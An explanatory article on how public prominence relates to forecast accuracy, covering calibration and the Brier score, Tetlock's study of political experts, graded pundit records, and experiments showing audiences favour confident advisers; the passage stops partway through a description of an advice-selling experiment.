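# Public prominence and forecast accuracy: how attention rewards confident, extreme predictions

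## What it means for a forecast to be confident, extreme or accurate

Researchers who study prominence and forecast accuracy ask whether well-known forecasters of politics, the economy or technology are less accurate than obscure ones, and whether confident or extreme predictions attract attention regardless of whether they come true. Prominence is the amount of public attention a forecaster gets, which researchers measure by counting media contacts, quotations or followers. A pundit is anyone who comments and makes predictions in public media, whether paid or not. The same questions apply to p(doom), the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, since well-known researchers and executives have publicly given their own estimates.

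Much of the vocabulary for judging forecasts comes from meteorology, where forecasters issue numerical probabilities every day and soon learn whether it rained.

### Confidence and distance from the consensus

A forecast is confident if it gives a probability near 0% or 100%. Forceful wording ("there is no way she loses") can also sound confident, but nobody can score it until someone turns it into a number. Meteorologists call confidence in the numerical sense sharpness. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists that maintains a guide to checking forecasts, defines sharpness as the tendency to predict extreme values. The group treats sharpness as a property of the forecast alone, so anyone can assess it before the outcome is known.

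The phrase "extreme forecast" can mean either a probability near 0% or 100% or a prediction far from the consensus, which is the average or median of many forecasters' predictions. A forecast can be extreme in one sense without being extreme in the other. If nearly everyone gives a president a 95% chance of re-election, a commentator who also says 95% is confident but conventional, while one who says 50% expresses no confidence in either result but is 45 percentage points from the others. For quantities such as inflation, a single figure shows only the distance from the consensus. A forecast of 9% when most others are near 3% is far from the consensus, but it doesn't show how sure the forecaster is.

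Accuracy is how closely forecasts match what happens, and neither confidence nor distance from the consensus determines it. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, an example from the working group's guide, is confident, conventional and nearly always right, but it is of little use. A forecaster who disagrees with everyone else may be the only one who has understood the situation, or may be wrong.

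Judging probability forecasts requires a set of them, because a single outcome seldom shows whether a forecast was accurate. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, 70% may still have been the best available estimate, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten.

### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) defines a forecaster as calibrated if, for any stated probability p, the event occurs in 100 × p percent of the cases given that probability. For example, events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time.

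Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked the calibration of about 169,000 rain forecasts for 42 places in the United States. The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of same-day rain 4,930 times, and rain fell on only 5.5% of those occasions. These forecasts were underconfident, since 5% would have been closer to the observed rate. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

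Overconfidence means stating more certainty than one's record justifies. A forecaster is overconfident if the events they give a 90% chance happen only 60% of the time. Their confidence would be justified if those events happened 90% of the time.

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) found that researchers had used "overconfidence" to mean three things: overestimation, or thinking you performed better than you did; overplacement, or wrongly thinking you are better than other people; and overprecision, or being too certain that your beliefs are correct. To test for overprecision, researchers ask a question with a numerical answer, such as the length of the Nile, and have participants give a range they are 90% sure contains it. Those ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. Of the three, overprecision is closest to what a forecasting record can reveal.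 A pundit who ranks himself above his rivals without good reason shows overplacement, even if none of his forecasts is too certain.

A useful forecaster needs discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A forecaster can also have discrimination without calibration. Someone who says 60% before every event that happens and 40% before every event that does not separates the two groups perfectly, but the probabilities are much too close to 50%. Both qualities matter for pundits, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored political experts on each in the study behind *Expert Political Judgment*.

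### The Brier score

The most common single measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts. In the notation of Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*,

BS = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated for event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores exactly 0.25, whatever happens.

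Suppose seven of ten events happen, and one forecaster gives each event a 70% chance while another gives each 100%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The first forecaster's squared error is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 for each of the seven events that happen and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 for each of the three that do not, for an average of 0.21. The second forecaster's is 0 for each of the seven and 1 for each of the three, for an average of 0.30. That is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time. Both forecasters favoured the right side seven times out of ten, so a count of correct calls would rate them equally. Dimitriadis and colleagues make the general point that such a count cannot distinguish between forecasts on the same side of 50%.

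Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, use a formula that shows where the difference comes from:

Brier score = difficulty + calibration error − resolution

Difficulty depends only on the share of events that happen, so no forecaster can change it. Here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. Resolution, which is closely related to discrimination, measures how well the forecaster sorts events into groups that happen at different rates. The table applies the formula to four ways of forecasting the same ten events.

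| Forecasts | Calls on the right side | Difficulty | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | none made | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70% every time | 7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 100% every time | 7 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 100% for five events, which all happen; 40% for the other five, of which two happen | 8 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The last forecaster says 100% half the time and has the best score. Extreme probabilities improve the score when the forecaster can tell which events warrant them. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the goal of forecasting as being as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

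Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through a similar case with ten real rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions. His version of the score adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure. On his scale, the actual forecasts, which varied by occasion, scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42 (0.21 on the modern scale). Brier warned that a forecaster who uses only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

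A commentator who sticks to easy questions will look better on this score than one who takes on hard ones, because even someone who knows the true chances exactly will average 0.25 on coin flips and 0.09 on events with a 10% chance. Hoessly therefore advises comparing scores only within the same population and context. A low score also does not prove that predictions are well calibrated. In Hoessly's simulations, predictions that overstated every risk by ten percentage points scored about 0.06 on one set of medical cases, while perfectly calibrated predictions scored about 0.17 on another.

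Chance also matters more when there are few forecasts to compare. If each of the ten events independently has a 70% chance, the forecaster who says 100% beats the one who says 70% whenever nine or ten events happen, which occurs about 15% of the time. On a single event, the forecaster who says 100% does better 70% of the time. An observer who remembers only one famous call therefore has almost no way to tell overconfidence from insight.

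### Stated and believed probabilities

The probability a forecaster states in public may differ from the one they believe. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, call any such difference hedging. The word usually implies caution, but under their definition a forecaster who believes 70% and announces 100% is also hedging.

The Brier score gives a forecaster no reason to do this. Someone who believes q and states p expects the event to happen with probability q, at a cost of (1 − p)², and to fail with probability 1 − q, at a cost of p². The expected score is therefore

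q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right does not depend on what the forecaster says. The second is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. A person who believes 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.30 if they say 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if stating one's belief is always at least as good as stating anything else, and strictly proper if it is always better, as it is under the Brier score.

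Many reasonable-looking measures do not reward forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If error is measured as the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of the squared distance, a person who believes an event has a 70% chance expects an error of 0.42 from saying 70% but only 0.30 from saying 100%. Jolliffe and Stephenson show that under this measure, anyone who leans even slightly to one side does best by claiming certainty.

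A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy for a forecaster who cares only about the expected score, but it does not correct a belief that is too certain. It also assumes that the score is the reward. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) observe in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that forecasters are rarely paid by proper score outside experimental laboratories, and that contests with one prize for the best score can encourage exaggeration.

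Public attention is even less like a proper scoring rule. Much of it arrives when the forecaster speaks, which may be years before anyone knows the outcome, and a guest booked for saying "certain" instead of "70%" keeps the fee even if the prediction is wrong. Few viewers keep a complete list of a pundit's predictions, so one remembered success can outweigh many forgotten failures. Even a forecaster who cared about the Brier score would have only a weak incentive not to exaggerate slightly. Overstating a belief by ten percentage points worsens the expected score by just 0.01, which a modest reward for sounding sure could offset.

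Observers see only what a forecaster says and have to infer what the forecaster believes. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) defined consistency as the match between a forecaster's judgement and the forecast, and distinguished it from quality, the match between the forecast and events. He called leaving uncertainty out of forecasts "an extreme form of inconsistency", in a passage quoted in Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*. By that standard, a pundit who privately thinks an outcome is 70% likely but announces that it will happen has given a bad forecast, even if it comes true.

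A forecaster's stated probability can differ from what they believe without any dishonesty. Forecasters at The Weather Channel adjusted rain probabilities only indirectly, by changing a description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", after which a computer program altered the probability to fit. Bickel and Kim suggest this may explain part of the error at low probabilities. In other cases the gap is deliberate. *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that forecasters with well-calibrated beliefs can appear overconfident because they overstate those beliefs to outdo a rival. A record of overconfident statements is therefore not enough to tell whether a forecaster's beliefs are too strong or only their statements are.

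### How prominence and accuracy could come apart

Four mechanisms could make prominent forecasters less accurate than others:

- The media may select people who are already confident, because a firm prediction makes a better quotation or a livelier broadcast.
- Audiences may prefer confident speakers and follow them whether or not they turn out to be right.
- Forecasters may inflate what they say beyond what they believe in order to get noticed.
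- Luck may pick the famous, since among many people who make extreme forecasts a few will be right by chance and become known for it.

These mechanisms can operate together, but they differ in what they imply about whether forecasters believe what they say. If the media select overconfident forecasters and audiences prefer them, the people who appear on television could sincerely believe their forecasts. Inflation requires forecasters to state a probability that differs from the one they believe. Luck can operate without anyone changing their behaviour, and if it explains why people became famous for one striking success, they should do less well afterwards.

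Years of deference and invitations may also make famous people overconfident. Their confidence would then result from prominence rather than cause it, and a researcher who compared famous and obscure forecasters at a single point in time could not tell which came first.

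## Track records of prominent political and financial commentators

*Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2005) describes the largest study of how well political commentators forecast. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, report that the participants were 284 people who commented or advised on politics and the economy as part of their work, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience. Tetlock counted forecasts made from the mid-1980s to 2003.

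### How Tetlock scored the experts

Accounts of the study give two different totals. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report about 28,000 predictions, while Tschoegl and Armstrong report 82,361 forecasts. Most questions had three possible outcomes, and the experts gave a probability for each. A third of 82,361 is about 27,454, so the larger figure almost certainly counts probabilities and the smaller one counts questions. The match isn't exact, as one would expect if some questions had only two outcomes, such as whether a Republican or a Democrat would win the presidency. On average, each expert answered nearly 100 questions.

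Tetlock typically asked experts whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or grow stronger at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. They rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. The questions covered subjects inside and outside the experts' own fields, and Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination.

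He compared the experts with several benchmarks. The easiest to beat was an imaginary chimpanzee throwing darts, which amounts to giving each of the three outcomes a one-third chance. He also used simple rules that predict more of the same, formal statistical models, Berkeley undergraduates, and "dilettantes", well-informed professionals without special knowledge of the subject.

The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than the simple rules. Experts beat the undergraduates but did about as well as the dilettantes. The statistical models beat everyone. Colvin's Fortune column, *Ditch the 'Experts'*, reports that the best experts could explain no more than 20% of the variation in outcomes, while crude algorithms could explain 25% to 30% and sophisticated ones 47%. Doctorates, long experience and access to classified information made almost no difference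 to accuracy.

The experts were also overconfident. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock said that when they were 90% confident something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time.

Overconfidence helps explain how knowledgeable people can score little better than a chimp. Suppose an expert gives 80% to a favoured outcome and 10% to each of the other two. The score is the sum of the squared errors for all three outcomes, so lower is better. The expert scores 0.06 when the favourite happens and 1.46 when it does not. The chimp, which gives each outcome an equal chance, always scores 0.67, so the expert has to be right 57% of the time to match it. An expert who is right half the time knows much more than the chimp, which would pick the correct outcome one time in three, but has a worse average score (0.76). If the same expert gave the favourite 50% and the others 25% each,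 the average would be 0.63, which beats the chimp.

### Hedgehogs and foxes

Style of thinking separated good forecasters from bad ones better than any other trait. Tetlock borrowed two labels for it from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who took them from the Greek poet Archilochus's line that the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. A hedgehog applies one favourite theory to many subjects and readily calls outcomes certain or impossible. A fox draws on many theories and sources and is comfortable saying "maybe". The labels mark the two ends of a scale, and there are hedgehogs of every political persuasion, from libertarians to socialists.

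Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs. According to Gardner and Tetlock, the hedgehog group did clearly worse than random guessing, while the fox group beat it and sometimes beat the simple rules too, though not by much. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own fields. Tetlock told the radio station WNYC that more knowledge made hedgehogs' forecasts worse, because they used it selectively to justify increasingly extreme predictions.

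Many of the hedgehogs' errors came from expecting too much change. In a newspaper column, Tetlock reported on ten-year forecasts by two groups of experts who had taken their theories to extremes. "Boomsters" gave an average probability of 65% to rosy developments, such as rapid growth across sub-Saharan Africa, but only 15% of these happened. "Doomsters" gave an average of 70% to bleak ones, such as the break-up of Canada or Nigeria, and 12% happened. If every forecast had equalled its group's average, the Brier scores would be about 0.38 for the boomsters and 0.44 for the doomsters, both worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

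Hedgehogs also learned less from their mistakes. Tetlock asked experts beforehand how much a given outcome should change their minds, then compared their later views with those required by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. When events went against them, foxes made 59% of the required change and hedgehogs made 19%. When events went their way, foxes made 60% and hedgehogs 80%. A hedgehog who is right half the time will therefore tend to grow more confident.

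According to Steve LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock tested several defences that hedgehogs might offer. No reasonable amount of extra credit for bold calls that came true made up for their misses. Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions helped both hedgehogs and foxes and left the gap between them in place. Giving partial credit for near misses helped hedgehogs more, since they had more misses to excuse, but only implausibly large credits closed the gap.

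Another defence was that some experts make predictions to influence events or please reporters rather than to be accurate. Tetlock found no relation between this motive and either thinking style or accuracy. His experts also took part anonymously, so exaggerating could not have won them attention. Both facts suggest that much of the overconfidence he measured was sincere, although experts who habitually overstate things in public may also do so in a private questionnaire.

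### What the study found about fame

Tetlock's evidence on fame is more modest than its reputation. On page 63 of the book, he reports that "balanced" thinkers, who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other", were less overconfident (r = .37) and less in the limelight (r = .28). He also found a positive correlation between overconfidence and media prominence. Louis Menand's New Yorker review, "Everybody's an Expert", reproduced by HKO, quotes Tetlock as writing that experts in demand "were more overconfident than their colleagues" who worked far from the limelight.

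The correlation coefficient, r, is 0 when two traits have no linear relationship and 1 or −1 when one can be predicted perfectly from the other. Squaring it gives the share of variation the two traits have in common, which is about 8% for an r of .28. The other 92% of the variation in experts' prominence has to do with other things, such as where they work, what they study and who knows them.

If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of .28 means that the less balanced of two randomly chosen experts would be the more prominent about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated. Among 284 experts split evenly by thinking style, about 84 of the 142 less balanced thinkers would be in the more prominent half, along with 58 of the 142 more balanced ones. The effect is large enough to matter to a television audience that hears hundreds of experts, but it is of little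 use for judging any one of them.

If the calculation included all 284 experts, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about .17 to .38. Crude measures of thinking style or fame would make the observed correlation weaker than the true one.

Popular accounts made a much stronger claim. Colvin wrote that fame was the only factor Tetlock had found that consistently differentiated experts, and that the more famous they were, the worse they performed. Nicholas Kristof of the New York Times, in a column excerpted on a Marquette Law School blog, also wrote that only fame consistently predicted accuracy, and that more famous experts were less accurate. Menand, quoted in *Punditry and Cognitive Bias*, wrote that better-known and more frequently quoted experts were likely to be less reliable.

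These accounts treat a finding about overconfidence as a finding about accuracy. Other things being equal, overconfidence makes a forecaster less accurate, but accuracy also depends on discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. A famous expert with good sources might be overconfident about everything and still discriminate better than an obscure colleague. The correlations on page 63 do not rule this out.

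The claim that fame was the *only* consistent predictor also conflicts with the book's main result, which was about thinking style. Kristof himself writes later in his column that the difference between foxes and hedgehogs mattered most.

Tetlock himself encouraged the stronger reading in his newspaper column, where he described sceptics who suspect that fame and accuracy are negatively correlated and said his results put them "closer to the truth". He argued that hedgehogs make more mistakes and also get more hits on Google. This argument is reasonable, but it links fame to overconfidence only through thinking style, which is modestly correlated with each. If style were the only connection, the correlation between fame and overconfidence would be .37 × .28, or about .10. Guessing that the more famous of two experts is the more overconfident would then be right 53% of the time. The true correlation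 could be higher, because fame and overconfidence may be connected in other ways.

Tetlock's data therefore support the claim that prominent experts were somewhat more overconfident than obscure ones. Prominent experts were probably also somewhat less accurate, but the data don't show that fame is a strong guide to accuracy. The publisher's description of the book, on De Gruyter Brill's website, is more careful than the magazine versions. It describes an inverse relationship between good judgement and "the qualities that the media most prizes in pundits", and does not mention fame itself.

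The correlations also do not show how the link arises. Tetlock wrote on the same page that causation surely runs in both directions. He suggested that overconfident experts may be more quotable and may also seek out attention. He told Knowledge at Wharton that a producer will pick an expert who confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia over one who expects the status quo to continue. That is a plausible account of how the media select guests, but Tetlock scored forecasts and did not observe producers choosing guests or follow unknown experts as they became famous.

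### Objections and replies

The economist Bryan Caplan argued soon after Tetlock's book came out that Tetlock had chosen questions on which experts were bound to look bad. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock*, he pointed to a rule in the book's appendix that questions had to pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Caplan took this to exclude questions that experts would find dumb, and therefore everything on which a field has reached a solid consensus. He accepted that experts are overconfident about controversial matters, but denied that Tetlock had shown them overconfident about their core findings.

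The objection that Tetlock left out easy questions is a good one against using the study to dismiss expertise. If experts are right 70% of the time when they say they are 90% sure on hard questions, and 99% of the time when they say they are 99% sure on an equal number of easy ones, their overall overconfidence falls from 20 percentage points to 10. But the objection is much weaker against the comparison between hedgehogs and foxes, or between famous and obscure experts, because Tetlock left out the easy questions for all of them.

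Tetlock has come to agree with much of this. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write that reviewers often exaggerated how poorly the experts had done, and that the original study did not show that experts were no better than dart-throwing chimps. The British politician Michael Gove cited the book during the Brexit campaign as a reason to doubt experts. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Tetlock called this "a somewhat dangerous misreading".

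The later paper also contains some evidence in favour of specialists. It scores forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, and forecasts from 1997 about which borders would change, over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The samples were small, and the paper classed people as specialists by their postgraduate training and professional identity, without testing their knowledge.

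The political scientist Paul Quirk went further in defending experts in 2010. He argued that they can give useful advice in many areas of policy despite their well-known disagreements, and that the main problem is that political actors seize on the most extreme expert views and overlook what experts agree on. If Quirk is right, the public may get a poor impression of experts even when most of them are sensible, because it mostly hears from the most extreme ones.

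In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) objected that Tetlock had selected experts who knew a great many facts about a country or subject, although prediction, in his view, depends more on theory and method. He prefers game theory, which models how people with conflicting aims will respond to each other. By his account, his models had outperformed rival methods in several published comparisons. That claim is compatible with Tetlock's finding that formal models beat human judgement, but it has little bearing on commentators, who seldom use such models on television.

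The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs in a response to Gardner and Tetlock. He granted that nobody is good at unconditional forecasts, such as whether unemployment will fall next quarter. But he said economists mostly work on conditional forecasts, such as how much a tax rise would bring in, and that sticking to a few simple principles helps with those. His example was Milton Friedman, a hedgehog who correctly argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down and would end in stagflation (high inflation and a stagnant economy).

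Gardner and Tetlock replied in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that examples are easy to find and that hedgehogs had done badly whenever anyone kept systematic score. They thought Cochrane's idea was worth testing but doubted it for two reasons. They knew of almost no evidence that experts predict policy changes, the usual conditions in such forecasts, any better or worse than they predict the consequences. And experts tend to become less accurate as they judge more complex combinations of events. Gardner and Tetlock also warned that conditional forecasts are hard to score, because a forecaster can always say that the government didn't adopt quite the policy he had in mind.

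Robin Hanson, another economist, thought a fair test was possible. In Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs*, he proposed scoring conditional forecasts only when their conditions came true. If one condition in four is met, the researcher has to collect four times as many forecasts to get the same number of results. Hanson accepted Tetlock's data as far as it went but criticized the hedgehogs' defenders, who claimed superior accuracy in areas Tetlock had not tested but showed no interest in helping to test it. Bueno de Mesquita answered that he had published forecasts in advance and had won a 2003 competition among about six quantitative methods. Hanson gave him credit for this but noted that such contests had not been open to a wide range of foxes.

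Some users of forecasts may want to hear from hedgehogs even if they are less accurate. Tschoegl, who spent six years as an economist for a Swiss bank in Tokyo, recalled that fund managers consulted several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. As a rule of thumb, he and Armstrong suggest talking to four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, then averaging the six forecasts. Tetlock's results indicate that including the hedgehogs would introduce little bias, because their average forecast was close to the foxes' average. The errors of an optimist and a pessimist who are both badly wrong can cancel out, but not for a television viewer who hears only one of them.

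### Commentators graded on their public statements

Famous commentators have little reason to take part in a study like Tetlock's under their own names. As Gardner and Tetlock point out, a poor score would damage their reputations, and even a respectable one would probably disappoint fans who credit them with deep insight into the future. Anyone grading them by name therefore has to work from their past public statements, and must decide which remarks count as predictions and how to score words such as "probably". The commentators also chose their own questions, and some are much easier than others.

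Five students at Hamilton College in New York State assessed the accuracy of commentators and politicians during the 2008 US election campaign. They collected 472 predictions that 26 newspaper columnists, television commentators and politicians made between September 2007 and December 2008 in major newspaper columns and on the three main Sunday political programmes (Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, 2011). They ranked the 26 by a "Prognosticator Value Score", which took account of how many predictions each person made and how many were right, wrong or hedged (*How Accurate Is Your Pundit?*, 2011). The economist and columnist Paul Krugman came first, scoring 8.2, and the columnist Cal Thomas came last.

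According to Hamilton College's *Welcome to beat the press*, only nine of the 26 did better than a coin toss. The sample averages 18 predictions per person, which is too few to support news reports that most pundits predict no better than a coin. At least 14 of 18 predictions must be right for a record to be significantly better than chance in a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level. A commentator whose true accuracy was 65% would reach 14 less than one time in five. Many of the commentators whose records were statistically indistinguishable from chance could therefore have had some skill.

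A coin flip is also an odd benchmark when people choose what to predict, because some predictions are much easier than others. Someone who predicts only the obvious should be right far more than half the time, but being right 40% of the time is good when picking the winner from eight candidates.

The students also found that liberals did better than conservatives and that people with law degrees did worse than people without them. The first result may be due in large part to the period they chose. Democrats won both the presidency and Congress in 2008, so commentators who tended to expect Democratic victories would have scored well that year whether or not they had any general skill.

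Alfred Cowles graded financial forecasters as early as 1933, in *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* He measured what investors would have earned by following published advice, so a call before a crash counted for more than one before a small dip. Sixteen financial services made some 7,500 recommendations of individual stocks between 1928 and mid-1932, and their picks did 1.43% a year worse than the average stock. Over roughly the same period, 24 publications that forecast the market as a whole did 4% a year worse than the average result of random forecasting. The best of the 24 records were little better, if at all, than the best Cowles would have expected from luck.

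Cowles also examined one famous forecaster, William Peter Hamilton, the editor of the Wall Street Journal, whose editorials on the market covered 26 years. Hamilton announced a change in the outlook 90 times and was right half the time. An investor who followed him would have made a decent return, but less than one who bought representative stocks and kept them.

CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, collected 6,582 public forecasts of the US stock market by 68 experts, most of them made from 2005 to 2012, and judged about 47% of the forecasts correct. The 50% expected from a coin flip may be too low a benchmark, since the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose in six of those eight calendar years. A count of right and wrong forecasts also can't show whether the experts were overconfident.

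Cowles, the Hamilton students and CXO Advisory all graded people who already had an audience. The students chose "solely the most popular prognosticators", according to a college account of their presentation. Their results show that prominent forecasters often do badly, but not that they do worse than obscure ones. Unknown stock market forecasters would probably have done about as badly, because prices already reflect most of what anyone knows. Tetlock's study, by contrast, includes both prominent and obscure experts, as does later work on sports pundits on Twitter, which compares their accuracy with their number of followers. But even Tetlock's obscure experts gave advice for a living, so his correlations describe differences among professionals, not between pundits and the general public.

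## How audiences respond to confidence, and how advisers adapt

Tetlock's prominent experts were somewhat more overconfident than his obscure ones, but his data could not show whether audiences preferred them for their confidence. Psychologists have studied this by inventing advisers who differ in how sure they sound, then asking volunteers whom they would trust, hire or follow. Because the researchers set each adviser's confidence, they know it didn't come from fame or skill.

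### The confidence heuristic

The confidence heuristic is the tendency to take a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, found evidence of it in three experiments. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident.

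In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), two advisers estimated the chance that each of 24 stocks would rise. They always leaned the same way, but the overconfident adviser's estimates were 15 percentage points further from 50%. If the moderate adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the overconfident one gave it 80%. Both predicted the right direction for 18 of the 24 stocks, and participants learned how the stocks had done.

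Two thirds of the students would rather hire the overconfident adviser anyway, according to *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), a press release from Stone's university, Wake Forest. The students also tended to think the overconfident adviser knew more, and in the third experiment confidence affected how many correct calls they thought each adviser had made.

Keren and Teigen reported a similar preference for definite probabilities in *Why is p = .90 better than p = .70?* (2001). Their explanation, as Sah and colleagues summarize it, is that a probability near 0% or 100% draws a sharper contrast between the possible outcomes, especially when there are only two. An adviser who gives such probabilities can also appear accurate more often.

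If each event in a series has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 90% will have a worse Brier score than one who always says 70%, but will come closer to the outcome seven times in ten. A listener who counts which forecaster came closer on each event will therefore prefer the overconfident one.

Price and Stone's overconfident adviser also came closer to the outcome on 18 of the 24 stocks, so the students may have been rewarding what looked like better forecasts, without inferring anything from confidence itself. Price and Stone acknowledged a related possibility, that the students found the extreme forecasts easier to tell apart. An overconfident pundit would benefit under either explanation. But if listeners judge forecasts one at a time, showing them more results won't necessarily stop them from preferring overconfident speakers.

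Relying on confidence is often sensible. Moore and Bazerman (2022), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, note that confidence and later performance usually go together, though not closely, probably because competence contributes to both. They also describe an experiment in which researchers told participants, at random, that they had done very well or poorly on a maths test, to raise or lower their confidence before a second test. Observers knew the feedback was random but still bet on the confident group, and they lost money because the two groups did about equally well. The observers may have believed that confidence improves performance, which is a different mistake from believing that it reveals knowledge.

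### Confidence and followers on Twitter

In *Pundits*, Smith and Wooten (2013) looked for the same preference in real audiences. They studied sports predictions because each game ends on a known date with a clear winner. Twitter suited the study because both amateurs and professionals make predictions there, and users choose whom to follow.

Starting a week before the 2012 baseball playoffs, the researchers collected every tweet that contained a team's name, nickname or city, more than a billion in all. They then searched for statements phrased as predictions and screened out those with the opposite meaning, such as "the Bears will not destroy the Dogs". This left 1.6 million predictions.

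Smith and Wooten judged confidence by the strength of the verb, using an existing ranking. A prediction that one team would "destroy" another counted as confident, but "beat" did not. Among people who claimed sports expertise in their profiles, they classed those with verified Twitter accounts, a status given to well-known people, as professionals and the rest as amateurs. They then estimated how the number of followers varied with accuracy and confidence, controlling for factors such as the account's age and how often its owner tweeted.

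Among professionals, predicting every game correctly was associated with about 3.5% more followers, and being confident every time with almost 17% more. The figures for amateurs were 7% and almost 20%. More accurate forecasters therefore tended to have slightly more followers in both groups, whereas popular accounts of Tetlock's work suggest they would have fewer.

The effect of confidence is modest in practice, because few people are always or never confident. Smith and Wooten list six verified accounts, five of which made confident predictions between 36% and 53% of the time. If 17% is the difference in followers between never being confident and always being confident, someone who went from being confident 40% of the time to 50% would gain only about 1.6% more followers.

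The figures probably also understate how much accuracy matters. The broadcaster Mike Greenberg got about two of his 13 predictions right, and the programme *Baseball Tonight* made 39 predictions. Records this short depend heavily on luck, and a noisy measure of skill makes skill look less important than it is. Many followers must also have signed up before the playoffs, so they can't have been reacting to these results. A liking for strong verbs is more likely to be a lasting habit that followers had seen for years.

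Strong verbs are a rough guide to a writer's confidence. Someone who writes that the Tigers will "destroy" the Yankees may be predicting a lopsided score or just cheering for the Tigers, and Tigers fans may follow them because they support the team.

Smith and Wooten concluded that the demand for confidence comes from audiences, not television networks. The pattern was much the same for amateurs, who have no network to please. This is good evidence against the idea that audiences put up with confident pundits only because television offers nothing else, but it doesn't show that networks have no influence. Amateurs who hope to turn professional may copy the style they see on television, and viewers may have learned to like it there. Producers could also magnify a mild public taste by booking only the most confident guests, which would turn a small advantage on Twitter into a very large one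 on air.

Popularity could also cause confidence, for instance if people with many followers write more forcefully because they have a crowd to entertain. Smith and Wooten compared accounts over a single short period, so they couldn't rule this out. A researcher who tracked the same accounts for several years could check whether the forceful language came before or after the new followers. The laboratory experiments show that confidence can win people over, but not how much of the pattern on Twitter it explains.

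### What advisers do when they compete for clients

If listeners reward confidence, advisers have a reason to show more of it. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, tested this in experiments where advisers tried to sell their advice. Advisers competed with other sellers in the first experiment, while in the second each had one customer and no rivals. They were overconfident in both, which helped them make sales, but competition increased their overconfidence. In a third experiment, competition had this effect even when some advisers were better than others.

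Moore described what appears to be the same research at a conference in 2009. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* reproduces a New Scientist report on the experiment, in which volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers.

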